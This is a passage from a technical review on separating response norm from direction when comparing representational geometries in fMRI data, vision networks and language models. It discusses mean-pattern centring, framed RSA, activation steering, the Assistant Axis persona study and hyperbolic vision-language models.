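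Partial RSA confirmed the role of amplitude. In NSD, the second set of scans, controlling for the sum form reduced the advantage from +0.116 to −0.009, while controlling for the difference form reduced it only to +0.048. The difference form also fits the brain's distances less well, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.88 for the sum form.

### Why a linear readout gave a different answer

Researchers can also compare a network with the brain by predicting each voxel's responses from the network's activations. If f_k(i) is the network's k-th feature for image i, the predicted response of voxel v is

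$$\hat y_v(i)=b_v+\sum_k w_{vk}f_k(i)$$

Leutenegger used ridge regression, which fits the weights w while penalising large ones. Each voxel's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to images not used in the fit.

Suppose a common profile adds a constant m_v to every response of voxel v. The intercept b_v rises by m_v, and the correlation over images does not change. Correlation distance can change, because it correlates two images' patterns across voxels, and m_v differs between voxels. For example, if three voxels respond to two images with (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the patterns are opposites and the correlation distance is 2. Adding the profile (10, 0, 5) to both gives (11, −1, 5) and (9, 1, 5), and the distance falls to 0. The first voxel still responds 2 units more strongly to the first image than to the second.

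With the readout, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. When features were averaged over a 4 × 4 grid of image regions, the median correlation over reliable V1 voxels was 0.086 for the trained network and 0.043 for the untrained one in THINGS, and 0.395 and 0.342 in NSD. The trained network scored higher in all eight NSD participants. Coarser and finer grids gave the same ranking.

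This was the study's planned main analysis, but it does not by itself show that the RSA result was wrong. A readout can give a large weight to a feature that hardly affects the distances, so it measures what a network's features can predict, not whether the two geometries match. An intercept absorbs only the constant profile. The variation in amplitude from image to image stays in the responses, and any feature that tracks contrast can help predict it.

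That may be partly why neither network did as well as a far simpler model. Maps of local brightness and contrast, averaged over the same grid, reached 0.106 in THINGS and 0.417 in NSD. The data therefore give little reason to consider either network a good account of V1.

### How much the study establishes

The NSD prediction is the strongest evidence in the study. Leutenegger committed to it before he had the relevant data, and it came true for every participant, which would have a 1 in 256 chance if each person's result were equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the other steps were exploratory. He wrote down predictions before each step, but often after seeing earlier results, and 24 of the 88 predictions failed. He also did not publicly register the plan for the main analysis, and he already knew some of the results when he ran it.

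The first NSD participant showed an untrained advantage of +0.013 under Euclidean distance, which suggested that the norms of the patterns might be responsible. This prediction failed, as only one of the other seven participants showed the same effect.

Leutenegger chose the sum form only after the simulation with artificial patterns described earlier, but before computing either form's fit to the real data. This makes it less likely that he chose the covariate late to get the result he wanted. The sum form also follows independently from the geometry of a common direction.

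The explanation is less complete for THINGS than for NSD. With unnormalised THINGS responses, removing the sum form reduced the advantage from +0.100 to +0.021, but the advantage remained positive in all three participants. The Euclidean advantage of +0.023 also remains unexplained, because a common profile does not affect Euclidean distances. Neither effect appears in NSD, so they may be specific to the THINGS images or to these three participants.

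The study also covers only eleven people and a few network designs. It has only one author, who used the language model Claude to write analysis code and draft most of the text.

### The dispute over subtracting the mean pattern

Leutenegger recommends centring or normalising voxels within each session, or over the images under comparison. Neuroscientists had disagreed about this step long before his study. Those who subtract the mean pattern want to remove what all conditions share, such as voxels that respond strongly to everything, so that correlations reflect what is specific to each condition.

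Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) object in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* that the mean pattern is a poor estimate of this common part, because it also contains the signal specific to each condition. Subtracting it therefore expresses every condition relative to the others. They simulated responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between halves and all other correlations were 0.3, so only faces had a reliable pattern of their own.

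Subtracting the mean of two conditions from each leaves half the difference between them, with opposite signs, so faces and houses correlate at exactly −1 within each half of the experiment. Between halves, the correlations given above imply about +0.29 for faces with faces and for houses with houses, and −0.29 for faces with houses. It would be unjustified to conclude that houses also have a reliable pattern or that the two categories evoke opposite activity, although the new correlations suggest both. Garrido and colleagues advise working with the original data in most cases, but accept that removing a common pattern may be necessary when all conditions are extremely similar or when researchers compare correlations between brain regions.

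The forced negative correlations matter mainly when there are few conditions. By the earlier formula for centred vectors of equal length, they average −1 for two conditions but only about −0.001 for 720 images, so they have little effect on Leutenegger's comparison.

Centring can also turn shared norms into shared angles, a problem that does not disappear with more items. Suppose four images evoke patterns with norms 1, 2, 4 and 8 in two systems. The patterns lie in a plane, at angles of 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° in one system and 30°, 0°, 0° and 30° in the other. Subtracting each system's mean pattern changes the correlation between the two systems' cosine distances from −0.40 to +0.81. In both systems, the weak patterns now lie on one side of the mean and the strongest on the other, so centring has introduced a radial confound that cosine distance avoided on the original patterns.

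The effect of centring can also depend on the timing of an experiment. Z-scoring a voxel's whole recording subtracts an average that includes the rest periods, so it removes less of the mean response to the images when the recording contains more rest. Changing the anchor also changes what amplitude measures. In NSD, amplitude's correlation with contrast energy was +0.26 without normalisation and −0.25 after normalisation within sessions.

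*When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* gives an argument for subtracting a different mean, each pattern's own average over voxels, which correlation distance already subtracts. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so activity they share adds up while differences between them partly cancel. Subtracting the average over voxels can correct much of this imbalance. The argument assumes that a voxel records a weighted average of neurons' activity with no negative weights, and a reviewer asked whether researchers widely accept that assumption. Even if the assumption is correct, the argument does not settle whether to subtract the mean pattern over images.

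Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Framed RSA*, propose keeping the average activation and making its contribution explicit. Their method adds two artificial patterns to the distance matrix, one with zeros everywhere (z) and one with the same constant everywhere (c). For a pattern x, the new squared distances are

$$d_{xz}=\|x\|^2,\qquad d_{xc}=\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-2\,x\cdot c$$

The distance to z gives the norm. Since x·c is proportional to the sum of the entries of x, the two distances together also give the pattern's average activation.

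They tested whether the matrix for a brain region in one NSD participant was most similar to the average matrix for the same region in the other seven. Framed RSA identified both brain regions and layers in copies of an image-recognition network more accurately than ordinary RSA. With many images, though, the average activations alone identified brain regions more accurately than framed RSA. One possible reason is that, for n images, framing adds only 2n + 1 distances to the n(n − 1)/2 already in the matrix. For 720 images, it adds 1,441 distances to 258,840.

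Framed RSA is useful when response strength helps define what a region does. It is unsuitable for testing whether two systems share anything besides response strength, because it is designed to add information about response strength to both matrices.

Partial RSA offers a check on the dispute over untrained networks without subtracting the mean pattern. In NSD, Leutenegger's sum-form control gave −0.009 on unnormalised data, close to the −0.012 from normalising within sessions. Neither objection to centring applies to the −0.009 result, so centring is unlikely to explain why the untrained network lost its advantage in that dataset.

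## When the radial coordinate is the finding

Leutenegger had good reason to remove response amplitude, because it was a distraction from his question. For a different question, the same step could be an over-correction that removes the evidence needed to answer it. Suppose two systems both place mild emotions near a neutral state and intense ones far from it. If a researcher asks whether the systems represent intensity similarly, removing each emotion's distance from neutral removes that similarity.

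### Nuisance, common cause or claimed structure

Whether to remove a radial coordinate depends on what causes it and on what the researcher wants to claim. In these diagrams, arrows run from cause to effect:

| Role of the coordinate | Causal diagram | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Prompt format → norm → distances in both systems | Remove it |
| Common cause | Intensity of an emotion → distances in both systems | Keep it to test for any agreement, remove it to test for agreement beyond intensity |
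| Claimed structure | Generality of a concept → norm → distances | Keep it and test it directly |

Formatting is a nuisance variable when some prompts use a chat template, others are plain text, and the template lengthens the vectors in both models. If meaning affects only the vectors' directions, residualising on the norm blocks the effect of format and keeps the effect of meaning intact. Token frequency is a similar nuisance variable in most studies of meaning.

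A common cause is harder to classify as a confound or a finding. If intensity shapes both a model's distances between emotions and people's similarity ratings, the model and the people do agree about something. But the agreement may be much simpler than "the model organises emotions as people do" suggests, so it is worth reporting the correlation with and without intensity.

If the claim is that norm represents generality, residualising on the norm guarantees a negative result. Generality affects the distances through the norm, so holding the norm constant blocks the effect under study.

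The correlations cannot show which diagram is right, because the norm could come from either format or meaning even if controlling for it reduces the correlation between two distance matrices to 0. To distinguish the two, a researcher can write the same content in several formats and different content in one format, then see which change moves the norm more. If both changes move it, regressing the norm on format and keeping the residual is better than removing the norm entirely.

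Removing a coordinate with two causes can also make unrelated systems appear to disagree. Suppose system X arranges items by format, system Y arranges them by meaning, and both format and meaning affect the norm. Suppose also that the two distance matrices are uncorrelated, but each correlates at 0.5 with the norm covariate. The partial correlation is then (0 − 0.25)/0.75, or about −0.33. It is negative because, among pairs with the same covariate value, a larger contribution from format means a smaller contribution from meaning.

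### What norm and direction carry in language models

Researchers can steer a language model by changing its activations while it generates text, for example to make the text more positive. Some steering methods preserve the activations' norm, on the assumption that concepts depend only on direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests this assumption on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two on sentiment and the others on truthfulness and toxicity.

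The first test used linear classifiers to detect each concept from the full activation vector, from the vector normalised to length one, or from the norm alone. Accuracy with full vectors ranged from 58% to 93%, depending on the model and dataset, and normalising the vectors changed it by at most 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy with the norm alone was 45% to 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For these concepts, normalising the vectors before comparing two models therefore loses almost nothing that a linear classifier can use. The result may not extend to concepts that come in degrees, and a linear classifier would miss a concept that made norms either very small or very large.

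A norm with no information about a concept can still dominate the distances between activations. At the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of the norms was 6% to 9% of their mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Pooling all prompt tokens raised this figure to between 100% and 479%, largely because the first token often has an extreme norm. Euclidean distances between Gemma's activations may therefore mostly reflect differences in norm, even though its norm predicted none of the concepts better than chance.

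The steering experiments tested whether the norm affects what a model does. Let x be an activation with norm r, s the unit vector for the concept, v the unit vector for the part of x perpendicular to s, and γ the target cosine with s. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods:

| Method | Steered vector | Keeps each norm | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + αs | No | No |
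| Addition, then rescaling | r(x + αs) / ‖x + αs‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | x turned towards s by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Matched addition and spherical steering produce the same direction and differ only in norm. Matched addition changes only the component along s, so if x starts perpendicular to s, its norm grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.15 when the cosine γ is 0.5 and 1.40 when it is 0.7. At high cosines, matched addition damaged the models' fluency and general knowledge much less than spherical steering did.

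Scaled spherical steering isolates the norm by varying β at a fixed direction. The table shows its effect on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of the unsteered model's value. It also shows the change in the target behaviour, such as the share of positive reviews, in percentage points:

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm 20% larger | Behaviour, original norm | Behaviour, norm 20% larger |
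|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer vectors nearly halved perplexity, while the behaviour varied by only 2.5 points across all the norms tested. Direction therefore mostly determined the effect on the concept, and norm affected how well the model kept working. The practical benefit is limited, because a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged.

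Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector can hold more information besides the concept. But the concept takes up the same share of the vector at every β, and these networks normalise each layer's input, so the next layer receives nearly the same values whatever the vector's length. Another possibility is that each later layer adds its output to the vector, and the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

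The norm may also matter for grammar. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, disturbed activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, by changing either their norm or their direction. To make the comparison fair, they moved each vector h by the same Euclidean distance δ in both cases. The scaling factor α and the angle of rotation θ are then

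$$\alpha=1\pm\frac{\delta}{\|h\|},\qquad \theta=\arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

For a vector of norm 20 and a displacement of 5, this means scaling by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by 14°.

Rotation raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as scaling did at a displacement of 1, and 5.4 times as much at a displacement of 5. But scaling did more damage on a test of whether the model preferred "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". At a displacement of 5, scaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points from a baseline of 89.5%, while rotation lowered it by 1.6 points.

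A classifier identified a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone and 29.7% from norm alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Norm also correlated at 0.142 with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Scaling reduced this correlation to 0.036, and Vardhan and Teja suggest that this reduction explains the grammatical errors. The original correlation is highly statistically significant, but depth accounts for only 2% of the variance in norm, so the reduction may be a small part of the explanation.

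The displacements were matched at first, but by the last layer the rotated vectors were 124 units from their original positions and the scaled ones 39, which helps explain why rotation raised the prediction error more. In TinyLlama, which uses a different normalisation step, the result reversed, with small changes in norm raising prediction error about five times as much as rotations did. So whether unit normalisation discards something a model uses has to be checked for each type of model.

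### The Assistant Axis

For personas, the radial coordinate plausibly measures how far a character is from the model's default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this distance in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and asked it 240 questions per role under each of five versions of the instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. They used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers that did. Averaging full and partial role-play separately gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

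After centring, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as the reviewer. The default persona lay 3% of the range from the assistant end. On the other leading components, it was much nearer the middle.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average over fully played roles. Its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Steering along the axis changed behaviour. Moving activations away from the Assistant end made models more willing to take on a role completely, and larger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses. A study of how far models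 depart from their default persona should therefore keep this coordinate.

However, the axis would be a radial confound in a claim that two models organise personas alike in general. For every pair of models, the roles' cosines with the first component correlated above 0.92. On the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. A high correlation between two models' persona distances could therefore come mostly from the first component, the only one that is similar across all three models.

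A broader claim about persona geometry would need agreement between roles that are equally far from the default. In Qwen, for example, the third component separates caregivers and counsellors from hackers and spies. A researcher could compare only roles at similar positions on the axis, or project the axis out of the vectors, as Hunter and colleagues did with the drift axis. Projecting out the Assistant Axis alone may not be enough. If its cosine with the first component is 0.71, a step along that component keeps 70% of its length, so the researcher should remove both directions.

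The comparison should then use all the remaining dimensions together, because matching components one by one can underestimate agreement. If two models share the same plane of variation but the main components in one are rotated 45° from those in the other, each component has a cosine of only 0.71 with its counterpart.

The style of the answers needs a control too. A model playing a ghost writes differently from one playing a reviewer, so the activations might differ because of the text rather than the persona. When the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the chat version, its components were nearly identical to the chat version's. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the persona dimensions already exist before chat training, but writing style could also explain the result. Recording activations on identical text under different role instructions would help separate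 the effects of persona and style.

### When radius is supposed to encode hierarchy

In some models, the radial coordinate is part of the design. Hyperbolic vision-language models match images with text in a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits tree-like hierarchies, with general concepts such as "animal" near the origin and specific ones such as "golden retriever" further out. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examines whether seven published models from three families, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, use the radius this way.

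The vectors lay so close to the origin that curvature stretched distances by at most 2.2%, so the region they occupied was almost flat. Norms can still encode hierarchy in a flat space, so the team tested them directly.

They took 100 image categories, paired each with its broader class, and counted how often the specific term had the larger norm. They compared this rate with the average after randomly re-pairing the terms. These are the results for the base-size models:

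| Model | True pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MERU | 61% | 61.0% |
| HyCoCLIP | 35% | 37.1% |
| PHyCLIP | 42% | 44.2% |

In MERU, 61% of true pairs had the expected order, but they were no more likely to have it than shuffled pairs, so the 61% is not evidence of hierarchy. The test could have missed a small effect, however. In simulations, a difference had to be about 13.5 percentage points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, and the largest difference in the published models was about 5 points.

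The shuffled comparison can also over-correct. If every specific term had a larger norm than every general one, true and shuffled pairs would both score 100%, and the comparison would show no difference even though the model was perfectly ordered. The raw rates show that the published models don't have such an order. But the comparison may have over-corrected for the copies of base-size MERU that Kim and colleagues trained with the original settings. In those copies, true pairs scored 82% to 85% and shuffled pairs 77% to 83%, so specific terms did tend to have larger norms, whether because of their meaning or their wording.

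To separate meaning from wording, the team regressed the norms on prompt length and compared specific and general terms within each broader class. The regression removes the suspected effect of prompt length from the radial coordinate and leaves the rest for testing. In the published base-size MERU, specific terms still had slightly larger norms (p = 0.0003 after correction for multiple tests). The other two models showed no clear difference.

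Another test asked whether norm helps predict how far apart two of the 100 categories are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The regression was

$$d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)=\beta_0+\beta_1d_{\cos}(i,j)+\beta_2|\rho_i-\rho_j|+e(i,j)$$

where ρ is the norm. Cosine distance alone explained 20% to 26% of the variance in tree distance, and adding the difference in norms raised this by at most 0.3 percentage points. A small increment could mean that norm and angle carry the same information, in which case crediting the shared part to angle would be unfair to norm. But norm differences alone explained at most 0.7%, so there was little to share. This test says less about whether norm encodes generality, because all 100 categories are specific. A model that gave every specific term the same norm would show no increment even if it gave general terms much smaller ones.

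The clearest radial signal came from captions. The team compared 935 captions of whole images with captions of regions within those images. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were designed to place the region captions nearer the origin. The whole-image caption had the larger norm in 98% of pairs for HyCoCLIP, 99% for PHyCLIP and 83% for MERU. True pairs followed this order more often than shuffled pairs, by 4.7 to 6.4 standard deviations across the published and retrained models.

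Whole-image captions also tend to be longer, so the team repeated the test on 92 pairs whose captions were similar in length. The results then ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 standard deviations. The published MERU had the lowest, down from 5.3 with all 935 pairs. The smaller sample may explain the entire drop, because the score for an effect of constant size is proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, and 5.3 × √(92/935) is 1.7. Length is also an unlikely explanation because CLIP, a similar model without a curved space, showed the opposite order when the team measured its vectors before normalisation.

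Adding norm to cosine distance explained at most 0.23 percentage points more of the variance in whether two captions came from the same image. In these models, norm therefore separates captions of whole images from captions of their parts, but this two-level distinction does not establish a graded hierarchy. Kim and colleagues treat the caption results as descriptive because they did not measure the test's false-positive rate.

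### How to word the claim

A report should name the part of the geometry in which two systems agree. For personas, with the default persona as the anchor, the possible results support different statements:

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the radial coordinates agree | Both models order the personas by distance from the default. We found no agreement in how the personas differ otherwise. |
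| Only the angular parts agree | Both models depart from the default in similar ways for similar personas, but they disagree about how far each persona departs. |
| Both agree | Both models order the personas by distance from the default, and they also agree about which personas depart from it in similar ways. |

Radial and angular agreement should be reported separately. The natural measure of radial agreement is the correlation of the radial coordinate across items, and the natural measure of angular agreement is the correlation between distance matrices computed from the directions. In the four-item example, reporting that "X and Y have similar geometries (r = 0.86)" would mislead readers. It would be accurate to report that "X and Y give the items identical norms (r = 1) but arrange their directions differently (r = −0.50)."

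Comparing norms is enough to show that models agree on norm, but showing that they agree on intensity also requires evidence that norm tracks intensity when length, format and frequency are held constant. To claim that a model uses the radial coordinate, a researcher has to change it and observe a change in behaviour, as Lu and colleagues did by steering along the Assistant Axis.
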